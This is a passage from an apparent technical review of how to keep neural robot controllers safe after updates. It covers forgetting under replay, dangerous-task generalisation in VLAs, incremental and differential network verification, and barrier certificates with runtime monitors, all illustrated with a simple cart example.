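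It is less clear how much the type of training matters. Zhu and colleagues cite reports that a VLA forgets much less when it learns from its own fresh attempts, through reinforcement learning, than when it copies demonstrations. But *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that models that take in images and text but don't control a robot still forgot when they learned a series of reasoning tasks by reinforcement learning. Penalizing changes from the earlier model's output probabilities did not prevent this, and it made the new tasks harder to learn. EWC had similar problems in the parking experiment, although it penalizes changes to weights instead of outputs.

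### What the replayed data leave out

Replay protects the behaviour that the stored examples cover, but those examples can easily omit rare hazards. Suppose the old data contain five recordings in which a person reaches into the robot's workspace. If engineers keep a random 2% of all recordings, there is a 90% chance that they keep none of the five. If they keep 20%, the chance is still about one in three. Keeping every recording of a known hazard is easy and sensible, but engineers can't do this for hazards nobody has identified.

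*Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to Liu and colleagues' study, measured something close to this. It repeated the Pi0 experiment with replay and confirmed that the model hardly forgot its old tasks under the original conditions. It then tested every saved version of the model on the same tasks under altered conditions, such as different lighting, camera position, object layout, robot starting position or instruction wording. The replay buffer contained no examples of these altered conditions.

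Pi0 did worse under altered conditions from the start, and far worse after learning more tasks. Its average losses in success rate on the four groups of tasks were 0.40, 0.48, 0.42 and 0.16, compared with at most 0.03 under the original conditions. The 0.16 comes from the hardest group, where Pi0 succeeded less often to begin with, so its success rate had less room to fall. Success under altered conditions often fell to almost zero after one or two new tasks.

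These results mean that repeating the old test suite after an update will show almost no forgetting if the suite resembles the replay data, even though the robot may now fail when someone moves the camera.

The network still seemed to hold the information needed for the old tasks. Ruiz and colleagues trained linear formulas to read the positions of the gripper and the object from the network's internal activity. Formulas trained under the original conditions did badly under the altered ones, but formulas trained under the altered conditions recovered much of the information. They conclude that the network still encodes this information, but in a form that no longer matches the one it uses under the original conditions. This fits with the quick recovery that Liu and colleagues saw, but a robot in service can't use the information until someone retrains its network.

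### Refusals and collision avoidance

All these VLA studies measure whether the robot completes its task. A model that puts the milk in the basket as reliably as before could still move faster or pass closer to a person's hand. There seems to be no published study from 2025 or 2026 that measures a VLA's collision avoidance before and after a series of updates, or that follows its refusals of dangerous instructions through later training.

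The closest evidence on dangerous instructions comes from *HazardArena* by Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026). They built pairs of tasks that need the same movements but differ in danger, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot or a power socket. They trained VLAs only on the harmless versions. In simulation, as the models improved at these, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. On a real arm, Pi0 completed 46.0% of the harmless tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. For handing objects to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin, the figures were 89% and 82%.

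The models learned a movement and applied it whenever an instruction required it. This differs from forgetting because they did not lose an earlier habit of refusing. Early in training, they could hardly do either version of a task. But the consequence for a maker is similar, because an update trained entirely on harmless examples can make a robot more dangerous.

Some forgetting may also happen earlier, when developers turn a model that understands images and text into a robot controller. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often lose some of their original abilities at this stage, and presents a training method that keeps more than 85% of the original performance on questions about images. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) found that harmful intent in an instruction was easy to detect from the internal activity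 of two base models but harder to detect after robot training. The resulting controllers also had no way to refuse.

Developers can teach refusals directly. When Chen and colleagues added an equal number of examples in which the robot approaches and then withdraws to the training data, completion of dangerous tasks on the real arm fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while success on harmless tasks hardly changed. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs where the safe and dangerous versions looked almost the same. The test covers only one round of training. If the next update used only ordinary task recordings, the new data would lack refusals, as it would other old behaviour, and developers would need to replay those examples too.

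## Reusing an old proof to check an updated network

Replaying old data makes a controller more likely to keep its safe behaviour, but doesn't prove that the controller has kept it. If the network is small enough, engineers can prove again that it meets its specification with the new weights, which can take anything from seconds to days. Because an updated network often behaves much like its predecessor, engineers can try to save time by reusing work from the old proof, an approach called incremental verification.

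### Bound, split and repeat

A complete verifier, given enough time, always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. Most complete verifiers use a method called branch and bound. To see how it works, suppose the controller in the running example is a small network with two ReLU neurons:

> u = −k·ReLU(x) + k·ReLU(−x)

The first neuron is on when the cart is to the right of the middle, and the second when it is to the left. The commands are the same as before, u = −kx. The disturbance can add or subtract up to 0.3, so the cart stays within its limits if 1.1x + u is between −0.7 and 0.7 for every x from −1 to 1.

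In the bounding step, the verifier calculates a range that is certain to contain every possible result. A simple method lets each neuron take any value in its range, independently of the rest of the system. Here each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so with k = 0.5 the command is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the upper bound on 1.1x + u is 1.1 + 0.5 = 1.6. That bound is too loose to prove anything because it combines a cart at the right-hand edge with a controller that pushes it further right, which never happens.

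The verifier then branches, meaning it splits the problem into two cases. In the first case, the first neuron is on, so x is at least 0, the second neuron contributes nothing, and 1.1x + u is exactly 0.6x, which is at most 0.6. In the second case, x is negative and the result is again 0.6x, which is never below −0.6. Every position belongs to one of the two cases, so the proof is complete. It took three bounding calls, one for the whole problem and one for each case.

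Practical verifiers use tighter bounds. If a neuron's input can be anything from −1 to 1, for example, they confine its input and output to a triangle around the bend in the ReLU function, so the bounds on the output still depend on the input. Larger networks still need many splits, which form a tree with the original problem at the root and the settled cases at the leaves. When a bound is too loose to settle a case, the calculation usually produces an input that might break the specification. If the real network does break it there, the verifier reports a counterexample and stops. Otherwise it splits the case again.

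A network with 300 neurons has 2^300 combinations of on and off, or about 10^90, so the method is practical only if the verifier can settle huge groups of combinations at once. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks therefore usually give up completeness. These verifiers still produce valid proofs, but they may return "unknown".

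### Starting from the old tree

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduced IVAN, the first general incremental method for complete verifiers. IVAN stores the tree of splits from the old proof and starts the new check at its leaves. If an update changes the cart's k from 0.5 to 0.45, the verifier checks the two cases directly, gets a new result of 0.65x in both, and finishes in two bounding calls instead of three. If the update lowers k to 0.35, the result is 0.75x, and the verifier finds a real counterexample at x = 1.

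IVAN reuses the old proof's tree of case splits, but not its bounds. Each neuron is either on or off for any given input, whatever the weights are, so the leaves of the old tree still cover every input. If the verifier can't prove the property for the new network at some leaf, it splits that leaf further. A poorly suited tree can therefore waste time, but it can't lead to a false proof. The new network must have the same arrangement of neurons as the old one because the splits refer to particular neurons.

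Starting from the leaves saves a limited amount of work. A tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes, so if the new network needs the same tree, the verifier avoids just under half of the bounding calls and the time spent choosing splits.

To save more time, IVAN also uses the old proof as a record of which splits worked. A split is useful if it tightens the bound in both of the resulting cases, so IVAN scores each split by the smaller of the two improvements. When the new check needs further splits, IVAN favours neurons whose splits scored well. It also removes splits that scored badly from the stored tree. To remove a split, it keeps the branch whose bound was closer to the bound before the split, discards the other branch, and applies the kept branch's remaining splits to both cases together.

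Ugare and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and four ReLU neurons. The specification is that the output plus 14 is never negative. For the old network, the verifier's first lower bound on this sum was −7, which was too low to prove the specification. The verifier needed four splits, which produced a tree with nine nodes, five of them leaves.

An update then changes the weights. Checking the new network from scratch again takes nine bounding calls, while starting from the old leaves takes five. The full method removes the first split, which achieved little, and one of the branches below it, leaving a tree with three leaves. The new network passes at all three, so the check takes three calls and no new splits.

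Other kinds of reuse may help less. Ugare and colleagues also started Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, from the old network's solution when checking the new network, but found no significant speedup.

### How far the weights can move

For small enough changes, the old tree is certain to work without further splits. Ugare and colleagues proved this for updates that change only the network's last layer. The change is small enough if

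> δ ≤ m / (‖C‖ · η)

Here δ (delta) is the size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights. The margin m is how far the old network was from breaking the specification, according to the bounds at the leaves. C contains the coefficients that the specification applies to the outputs, and ‖C‖ is their combined size. η (eta) is the largest possible size of the signals entering the last layer.

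A change of size δ, applied to signals of size at most η, can move the outputs by at most δη, so the quantity in the specification moves by at most ‖C‖δη. If this bound is no more than the margin, every leaf that passed before will pass again.

For the cart with k = 0.5, the margin is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and ‖C‖ is 1. Only one of the two neurons is on at a time, with an output of at most 1, so η is also 1. Lowering k by d changes two weights by d each, a change of size √2·d. The old proof still holds if d is at most 0.1/√2, or about 0.07, so k can fall to 0.43. The true limit is 0.4. The formula's limit is slightly stricter than necessary because it counts the changes to both weights, although only one of them matters at any position.

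For an update this small, engineers only need to measure how much the weights changed, an idea that certified weight regions extend much further. But the theorem doesn't cover changes to earlier layers, and AgiBot's fleet learning changed the whole part of the network that generates movements. Ugare and colleagues also left a theory of their full method, which includes pruning and reordering, to future work.

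### Where the time savings disappear

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks that classify small images of digits or objects. The specification required that slightly changing the brightness of any or all of the pixels in a given image would not change the network's answer. They also tested it on the ACAS-Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, so the verifier could split the ranges of the inputs instead of the states of neurons.

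The updates came from quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the network runs faster or uses less memory. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as a check from scratch on the image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS-Xu. The savings were largest on hard problems. In the best case, pruning reduced a tree of 345 nodes to 28, and the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7.

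The researchers then changed every weight at random by up to 2%, 5% or 10%. The table gives IVAN's speed relative to a check from scratch, so a figure below 1 means reusing the old proof took longer.

| Image classifier | Neurons | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
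| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Objects, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Objects, wider | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Objects, deeper | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

Eight-bit storage changes the weights more than 16-bit storage does, and reusing the old proof saved less time on every network. With random changes of 10%, four of the five networks were quicker to check from scratch, because the old splits no longer suited them.

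Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2% test is harsher than practical updates such as quantisation, pruning (removing unimportant weights) and fine-tuning, which often affect some layers much more than others. They may be right about the size of the changes, but they did not test a network after further training. Unlike quantisation, training on a new task is meant to change the network's behaviour, so the savings after a learning update could well be smaller than those in the first two columns. Engineers who aren't sure can run both checks in parallel and use whichever finishes first.

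### Finding a bad update quickly

A verifier can reject an update as soon as it finds one counterexample, so checking the leaves in a good order can save a lot of time. The order hardly matters when the update is safe, because the verifier must then settle every leaf. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, a method that uses the old proof to estimate which leaves are most likely to contain a counterexample and checks those first. One version always takes the most likely leaf. A more balanced version sometimes tries less likely ones too, in case the old proof is a poor guide to the new network.

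Zhang and colleagues tested Olive on 1,445 problems from 15 image classifiers. Olive clearly outperformed earlier methods, including IVAN, when a counterexample existed, and did about as well as IVAN when the specification held. Quick rejection is useful to a manufacturer that checks frequent updates, because the counterexample gives engineers a specific input to examine.

### Conflict reuse requires unchanged weights

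*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, March 2026) also uses the word "incremental" but solves a different problem. It adds a method to Marabou, an established verifier. When Marabou finds that no input that produces a certain combination of on and off neurons can break the specification, it records that combination as a conflict. In later checks, it can skip every case that contains the same combination.

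Unlike IVAN, this method reuses conclusions from the old proof. Reusing them is valid only if the new question is a refinement of the old one, meaning the network is the same and the sets of inputs and forbidden outputs are the same or smaller.

A recorded conflict can become false when the weights change. With k = 0.5, the verifier can record that the cart never breaks its limits while the first neuron is on. This record remains correct if engineers narrow the range of positions, but if an update lowers k to 0.35, the violation at x = 1 occurs with the first neuron on. A verifier that kept the old conflict would skip that case and could report an unsafe controller as safe.

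Within one version of a network, the method saves time. Elsaleh and colleagues used it to find how much an image of a digit can change before a classifier's answer changes, which takes a series of checks with different limits. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.35 times. The largest speedup, 1.92 times, came in proofs about a controller for docking a spacecraft, where the verifier repeatedly divided difficult sets of inputs into smaller ones. Those proofs came from a training loop that retrained a network whenever the verifier found a counterexample. Each retraining changed the weights, so the verifier could reuse conflicts between parts of the same check but not in checks of the next version.

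Like IVAN, *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reuses the leaves of a search tree, but for a series of questions about one network. Both methods could speed up the many separate checks that a single update needs, but neither makes evidence from the previous version valid for the new one.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

Differential verification compares the old and new networks directly. The simplest approach, bounding each network's output separately and subtracting, gives a loose bound on the difference. For the cart, the command is between −0.5 and 0.5 when k = 0.5, and between −0.45 and 0.45 when k = 0.45. From those ranges alone, the two commands could differ by 0.95, but they never differ by more than 0.05 because both controllers respond to the same position.

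A differential verifier keeps track of this by sending the same set of inputs through both networks together, one layer at a time. If W stands for a layer's weights, then before the ReLU step

> difference after the layer = W_new × (difference so far) + (W_new − W_old) × (old signal)

The first term carries forward the differences from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of this layer's changed weights. If the update also changes the layer's biases, that difference is added too. When the weights hardly change, both terms stay small. The verifier also has to bound the effect of each ReLU on the difference, which is harder when the neuron may be on in one network and off in the other.

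Teuber, Kern and Janzen (2025), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, represent these differences with zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points formed by starting at a centre and adding several fixed directions, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Several quantities can share the same multipliers, which preserves the connections between them. Their verifier, VeryDiff, was tested against other tools on proving that two networks' outputs differ by no more than a chosen amount, ε. Its median speedup was more than 10 times in eight of the nine comparisons and 4.5 times in the ninth. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) applies zonotopes to quantisation, and *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) applies the differential version to a network's sensitivity to small changes in its input.

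A small difference between outputs preserves a safety result only if the old result had enough margin. With k = 0.5, the cart's 1.1x + u is never more than 0.6 from the middle, and the limit is 0.7. Any new controller whose commands are always within 0.1 of the old ones is therefore safe. This bound covers k = 0.45, where the difference is at most 0.05, but not k = 0.35, where it reaches 0.15. It also excludes k = 0.7, which is safe but differs by up to 0.2, so engineers would need an ordinary check of that new network.

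If the maker had originally verified k = 0.4, which only just meets the limit, there would be no margin, and even a tiny difference could violate it. Engineers who expect to update a controller should therefore store the margin from each proof as well as the verdict. The comparison must also cover every input in the original specification. According to Teuber and colleagues, researchers have often tested such comparisons only on small regions around individual data points.

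Margins matter even more when a network chooses between options. Suppose it scores "turn left" at 5.1 and "go straight" at 5.0. If an update lowers the first score by 0.06 and raises the second by 0.06, the scores have barely changed, but the robot now goes straight. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the differences between two networks did not help prove that they always make the same choice, and they argue that this is a basic limit of the approach.

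They instead proposed a weaker guarantee, in which the new network must make the same choice as the old one wherever the old one's confidence was high enough. VeryDiff proved this for more than four times as many cases as α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, the median speedup was more than 300-fold. However, the guarantee doesn't cover inputs on which the old network's confidence was low.

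This method suits pruning and quantisation, which are meant to preserve the old network's behaviour. A robot that has learned a new task should sometimes behave differently, so no proof of overall similarity will succeed. Engineers could still compare the two networks only in situations where the behaviour should stay the same, such as when a person is close by, but those situations are hard to specify for a controller that works from camera images.

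### Repairing a stored proof

Verifiers are complicated programs and make mistakes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, made one such error, the runner-up, Vibecheck, made none, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, made 94. Vibecheck's two developers built it in two months, mostly with Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.8.

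One remedy is a proof certificate, a detailed record of the proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. Marabou can already produce these certificates, but the competition's organisers say that making them compulsory is a longer-term goal.

For branch and bound, the record can consist of the tree and a short calculation for each leaf. In the cart's first case, with k = 0.5, the calculation multiplies the known bound x ≤ 1 by 0.6 to get 0.6x ≤ 0.6. After an update to k = 0.45, the quantity to bound is 0.65x. The old calculation still covers 0.6x, and the remaining 0.05x is at most 0.05, so the total is at most 0.65. This correction repairs the leaf without a new search. With k = 0.35, the bound on the remainder is 0.15 and the bound on the total is 0.75, which is too large, so the repair fails and the verifier has to work on that leaf again.

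In a deep network, each layer adds remainders of this kind, and the checker needs new ranges for the new network's neurons. If most leaves need only a small correction, as hoped, the verifier can spend its time on the rest. An earlier method by Ugare and colleagues transferred parts of proofs between similar networks, but it worked only with incomplete verifiers and certain kinds of change to an image. How often such repairs would succeed after a robot has learned a new task is still unknown.

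### The largest networks that verifiers can handle

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for it on a computer with one graphics card, with time limits averaging 20 minutes per problem. Each specification covered only small changes to one image, in some cases to a single pixel, rather than a broad set such as every image of a hand near a gripper.

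Verification can work well when a network is small and has few inputs. Three tools solved all 186 problems in the ACAS-Xu benchmark, with a limit of about two minutes for each. The problems cover wide ranges of aircraft positions and speeds, but each network has only about 13,000 weights.

VLAs are built from transformers, which are harder to verify because their signals multiply one another as well as passing through simple functions such as ReLU. The competition's vision transformers had only two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights. The specifications allowed each pixel's brightness to change by at most 1/255 of its range, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. α,β-CROWN proved 61.5% of the 200 specifications. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all of them, but some may be false. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the problems with counterexamples, and they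 warn that it may not expose false proofs. ACT also had ten errors on other benchmarks. Proof certificates would make it possible to check ACT's answers.

Researchers have obtained bounds for larger transformers by accepting weaker guarantees. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied the text model GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. For small changes to the model's internal representation of a text, its method certified the predicted next word in 40% of 50 examples. But the method depends on multiplying the estimated error by a safety factor chosen by experiment. A factor of 1.5 certified 54% of the examples but gave some incorrect bounds. A factor of 2 removed all the observed mistakes, which is good evidence that the bounds are correct but not a proof.

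The VLAs in the forgetting experiments have about three billion weights, more than 20 times as many as VGG16. The largest network in IVAN's tests had 9,508 neurons. Making such checks two or four times as fast would help a maker whose controller a verifier can already handle, but VLAs would still be too large to verify. The competition's new specification format does allow several networks in one problem, so developers can now state comparisons between an old and a new version in a standard way.

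Most of these proofs also cover only a single use of the network, in which one set of inputs produces one set of outputs. That is enough for the cart, but not for most robots. An arm 10 centimetres from a person may satisfy a minimum-distance rule yet be moving so fast that no command the network gives next can stop it in time.

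## Rechecking the robot's motion with a stored certificate

Whether an arm near a person can still stop depends on both its distance and its speed. Suppose the arm can lose at most 2 metres per second of speed every second. It then needs v²/4 metres to stop from a speed of v, so engineers can define

> B = v²/4 − d

where d is the distance to the person in metres and v is the speed towards them. At 10 centimetres and 1 metre per second, B is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. The value is positive, so the arm will hit the person even if it brakes fully. At half that speed B is about −0.04, and the arm can still stop in time.

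A function like this can serve as a barrier certificate, which proves that the closed loop never enters an unsafe region. Its input is the robot's state, meaning the quantities that determine how the robot moves next, such as positions and speeds. It has to meet three conditions:

- Start: B is zero or negative wherever the robot may begin.
- Separation: B is positive in every unsafe state.
- Step: if B is zero or negative now, it is still zero or negative after the controller's next command.

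A robot that starts with B at or below zero therefore stays there and never reaches an unsafe state. For the cart in the running example, B = |x| − 1 works. The cart starts in the middle, where B is −1, and B is positive beyond the limits. With k = 0.5, the next position is at most 0.9 from the middle, so B is at most −0.1 after any step.

A Lyapunov function instead proves that the robot settles at a goal. It is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. If nothing disturbs the cart, |x| is a Lyapunov function for k = 0.5, because each step cuts the distance to the middle by 40%. It remains one for k = 0.35, where each step cuts the distance by 25%. But disturbances can push the cart past its limits when k = 0.35, so a maker that rechecked only the Lyapunov function would approve an unsafe update.

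### What an update leaves valid

The controller appears only in the step condition. If the starting states and unsafe states stay the same, engineers can keep the old certificate after an update and check only that condition with the new controller.

Finding a certificate is usually the hard part. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four small simulated systems, including a pendulum and an underpowered car on a hill. The original certificates, which were neural networks, took between 617 and 1,260 seconds to compute.

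The step condition also reduces safety over unlimited time to a check on a single command. For the cart, 1.1x + u must lie between −0.7 and 0.7, which a network verifier can check. VerSAILLE, a method from *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), applies the same idea to more complicated systems. It starts from a control envelope that engineers have already proved safe. The envelope is a rule for which commands are allowed in each state. At the cart's right-hand edge, for example, it allows any command from −1.8 to −0.4. *Vancomycert* (2026) explains that VerSAILLE derives a specification for the network from the envelope, and that any network meeting this specification inherits the safety guarantee for unlimited time. After an update, engineers would need to repeat only the proof about the network, perhaps with an incremental verifier such as IVAN.

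If no such envelope exists, engineers can check the step condition on a grid of states, with an allowance for how much the result could change between grid points. With 100 values for each state variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points, but one with six needs a trillion.

### How far the commands can move

Engineers can sometimes skip even this check if they know how easily the old controller passed. Let m be the slack, meaning that B was never above −m after a step from any state where it was zero or negative. Let ε be the largest difference between the old and new commands in those states, and let L be the most that B can change after one step for each unit of change in the command. Then

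> B after the new command ≤ B after the old command + L·ε ≤ −m + L·ε

If L·ε is no more than m, B is still zero or negative after every step, and the update is safe.

For the cart, changing the command by some amount moves the next position by the same amount, so L is 1. The slack at k = 0.5 is 0.1, so the rule gives the same limit as the comparison of network outputs: k = 0.45 passes and k = 0.35 fails. An update to k = 0.9 also fails and needs the full step check, because the rule depends on the size of the change but not its direction. That update would push the cart harder towards safety, and the cart would never be more than 0.5 from the middle after a step.

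For a neural network, engineers also need a proven value for ε, which must cover states that never appear in the logs. Differential verification can supply one if the networks are small enough.

### When the step check fails

The check may fail only because its grid is too coarse. Suppose engineers test k = 0.45 at positions 0.2 apart, from one edge of the track to the other. At the edge, B can reach −0.05 after a step. But some positions are 0.1 from the nearest grid point, so a simple check adds an allowance of 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.065. The total is 0.015, and the controller fails. With points 0.1 apart, the allowance halves and the same controller passes.

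Sometimes an updated controller is safe but the stored certificate no longer proves it. With k = 0.5, the maker could have used B = |x| − 0.8, since a cart within 0.8 of the middle gets no further than 0.78 in one step, leaving a slack of only 0.02. With k = 0.45, the cart can reach 0.82, so this certificate fails, although |x| − 1 still works. A maker that expects updates should choose a certificate with plenty of slack, even if another describes the robot's usual motion more closely.

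When the certificate is a neural network, engineers can retrain it on counterexamples. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes a loop that trains a controller and its certificate together, then uses the verifier Marabou to search for a state that violates one of the certificate's conditions. The loop adds several points around each counterexample to the training data, so the networks also learn to handle nearby states. If the verifier finds no more counterexamples, this proves that the conditions hold. Because the loop may also have changed the controller, engineers need to test again whether it does its job.

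Lv and colleagues' method responds to a new obstacle rather than a new controller, and repairs the certificate only near that obstacle. It first adjusts the certificate's last layer. With the controller fixed, the certificate's conditions are linear in that layer's weights, so a standard optimisation program can solve them quickly. If that fails, the method also adjusts the controller near the obstacle, and as a last resort it retrains both networks there.

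In the runs that Lv and colleagues report in detail, repairs that changed only the last layer took between 11 and 86 seconds, including verification. The longest repair took 932 seconds. Retraining everything took between 1,114 and 1,516 seconds when it worked, and often failed to finish within two hours. On all four systems, however, the first new obstacle also required a change to the controller. The last-layer calculation should also work after a controller update, because the conditions remain linear for any fixed controller, but Lv and colleagues did not test this.

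No new certificate can help when k = 0.35, because a steady push takes the cart past its limit, so the maker has to reject the update. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) builds this decision into training. Its method fixes the candidate's weights and looks for a certificate of stability or performance. If there is none to be found, the candidate can go back for more training, with a penalty for the size of the violation. More training may not produce a controller that passes, but the guarantee for any controller that passes holds regardless of how training produced its weights.

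Without a model of the robot, retraining can improve a certificate but can't prove that it is valid. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024), Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger simulated a delivery drone with eight state variables flying among 1,024 others. They collected states in which the drone or its certificate broke a condition, then retrained both the controller and certificate networks on them. The share of time the drone spent in safe states rose from 94.0% to 99.1%, compared with 96.6% when they retrained only on unsafe states.

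The step condition held 45% of the time before this repair and about 91% afterwards. A proof needs it to hold in every relevant state, including those the drone never visited. A broken certificate can also be a poor predictor of danger. Before the repair, the drone was safe 94% of the time even though its certificate failed more than half the time. Yu and colleagues note that their method does not guarantee that a repaired controller is correct.

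### Checking the certificate during operation

A robot visits only a tiny part of its possible states, so a full check of its certificate covers many that it will never enter. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) checks the certificate just ahead of the robot instead. At each step, a monitor calculates a region containing every state the robot could reach within a set time. If the region includes an unsafe state, the monitor checks the certificate's conditions along the part of the certificate's boundary that lies inside the region. If a condition fails, the monitor triggers a fallback, such as a backup controller.

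The monitor needs a model of the robot and the limits on its commands, but not the controller's weights, so engineers could replace the controller without rebuilding the monitor. The test simulated one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a new command every 0.1 seconds. Checking up to 20 seconds ahead took the monitor less than 16 milliseconds per step on average. Full verification took 50 seconds for the smallest certificate, which had two layers of eight neurons, and had not finished after two hours for one with eight layers of 16 neurons.

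For that larger certificate, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Many of the violations found by looking further ahead are in places the satellite might never reach. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the fallback may also come too late if the satellite is already close to leaving the certified region.

*Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues, 2024) uses no model. It fits a curve to the robot's last few states, extends the curve slightly into the future, and calculates the safety level at the predicted state, which can be the value of a barrier certificate. The tests used a small racing car and a simulated F-16 with 16 state variables. The method can warn that B is about to become positive, but it doesn't check whether the certificate is valid for the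 current controller.

Observed motion can also provide evidence about the step condition. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a barrier certificate B for systems with random disturbances. B must never be negative, must be at least 1 in unsafe states, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold and B starts at 0.02, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 2%.

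The monitor tests the last condition by betting against it. It starts with a score of 1 and, before each step, chooses a stake based on recent changes in B. After the step, it multiplies the score by 1 + stake × change in B. If the certificate is valid, the score can't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 during a run is at most one in 20. A score that high is strong evidence that the certificate no longer fits the robot's behaviour.

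Cao and colleagues tried this on the VLA π0.5 with three tasks, such as opening a drawer. They counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. They introduced faults that turned the commands in the wrong direction or pushed the hand with a constant force. Without the monitor, the arm left the workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When the monitor's alarm stopped the arm, that number fell to 19. Some of the remaining failures happened within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up. The monitoring took 0.43 milliseconds per step.

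The team set the monitor to raise alarms early, which weakened the guaranteed limit on false alarms to about 27% per run, although the monitor raised none in fault-free runs. Stopping the arm also did not help the robot finish its task, which it completed in only 10 of the 180 runs. After Cao and colleagues used the recorded runs to correct the VLA's commands, the robot completed the task in 101 runs and left the workspace once. The monitor still raised an alarm in 33 runs, so the correction had not removed all the evidence against the certificate.

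### Errors in the model and in the measured state

All these checks use a model to predict what each command will do, except where engineers rely on observed motion alone. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Barriers* that a payload or wind can change a drone's motion enough to compromise its safety. Engineers can reserve part of the slack for model errors, but an update uses the same slack. For the cart, k = 0.45 uses 0.05 of the available 0.1. If the true next position can also differ from the prediction by 0.06, the total is 0.11, and the cart can reach 1.01.

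The size of the model error can itself depend on the controller. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the old controller is always safe. Engineers measure the model error under that controller and design a new one with enough slack to cover it, but the new controller is certain to leave the safe region. The example is extreme, because the model reverses the effect of every command, but data from the old controller would not have revealed the danger.

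Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues increase the error allowance in proportion to the change in the controller. In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, they wanted the allowance to cover the model error in at least 90% of runs. An allowance measured once, under the first controller, covered the error in 66.8% of runs after later updates, while theirs covered it in 99.8%. None of the methods caused a collision in this test, so the benefit was a valid guarantee, not fewer accidents. The controllers differed only in how much allowance they used, which is a much smaller change than retraining a network. The researchers acknowledge that the theoretical allowance grows exponentially with the length of the run. Engineers can try to estimate a smaller one from data.

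The conditions of a certificate learned from sampled states might also fail between the samples. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) bounds the error from sampling, and the bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/(d+2)), where N is the number of samples and d the number of state variables. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples with two variables and 256 times as many with six. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists as an open problem whether learned certificates remain valid under such errors and under changed conditions.

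Rechecking is harder still when the controller uses camera images. A barrier certificate takes positions and speeds, and the drone in Yu and colleagues' experiment received the states of the eight nearest drones directly. A VLA receives images, so checking the step condition in a single state would mean covering every image its cameras might record there. The margin rule has the same problem, because the largest difference between two VLAs' commands may occur on an image nobody has recorded.

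## Certifying a region of weights before learning begins

Incremental verification and certificate checks both begin after training has produced a new controller, and they may reject it. Engineers can instead prove in advance that every controller whose weights lie in some set is safe, then let training change the weights freely within that set. No update then needs a new proof, however often updates arrive and whatever data or algorithm produced them.

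For the cart in the running example, the safe set is the range of k from 0.4 to 1.8. The training program takes its usual steps, and if k lands outside the range, the program moves it to the nearest end. For example, a step to 0.35 becomes a step to 0.4. EWC only penalises changes to important weights, so it would have allowed the step to 0.35 if the reward was large enough.

With thousands of weights, the safe set has a shape too complicated to compute exactly, so researchers look for a simple shape that fits inside it. They usually choose a box, which gives each weight its own lower and upper limit. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) used such boxes to limit how much a classifier can forget.

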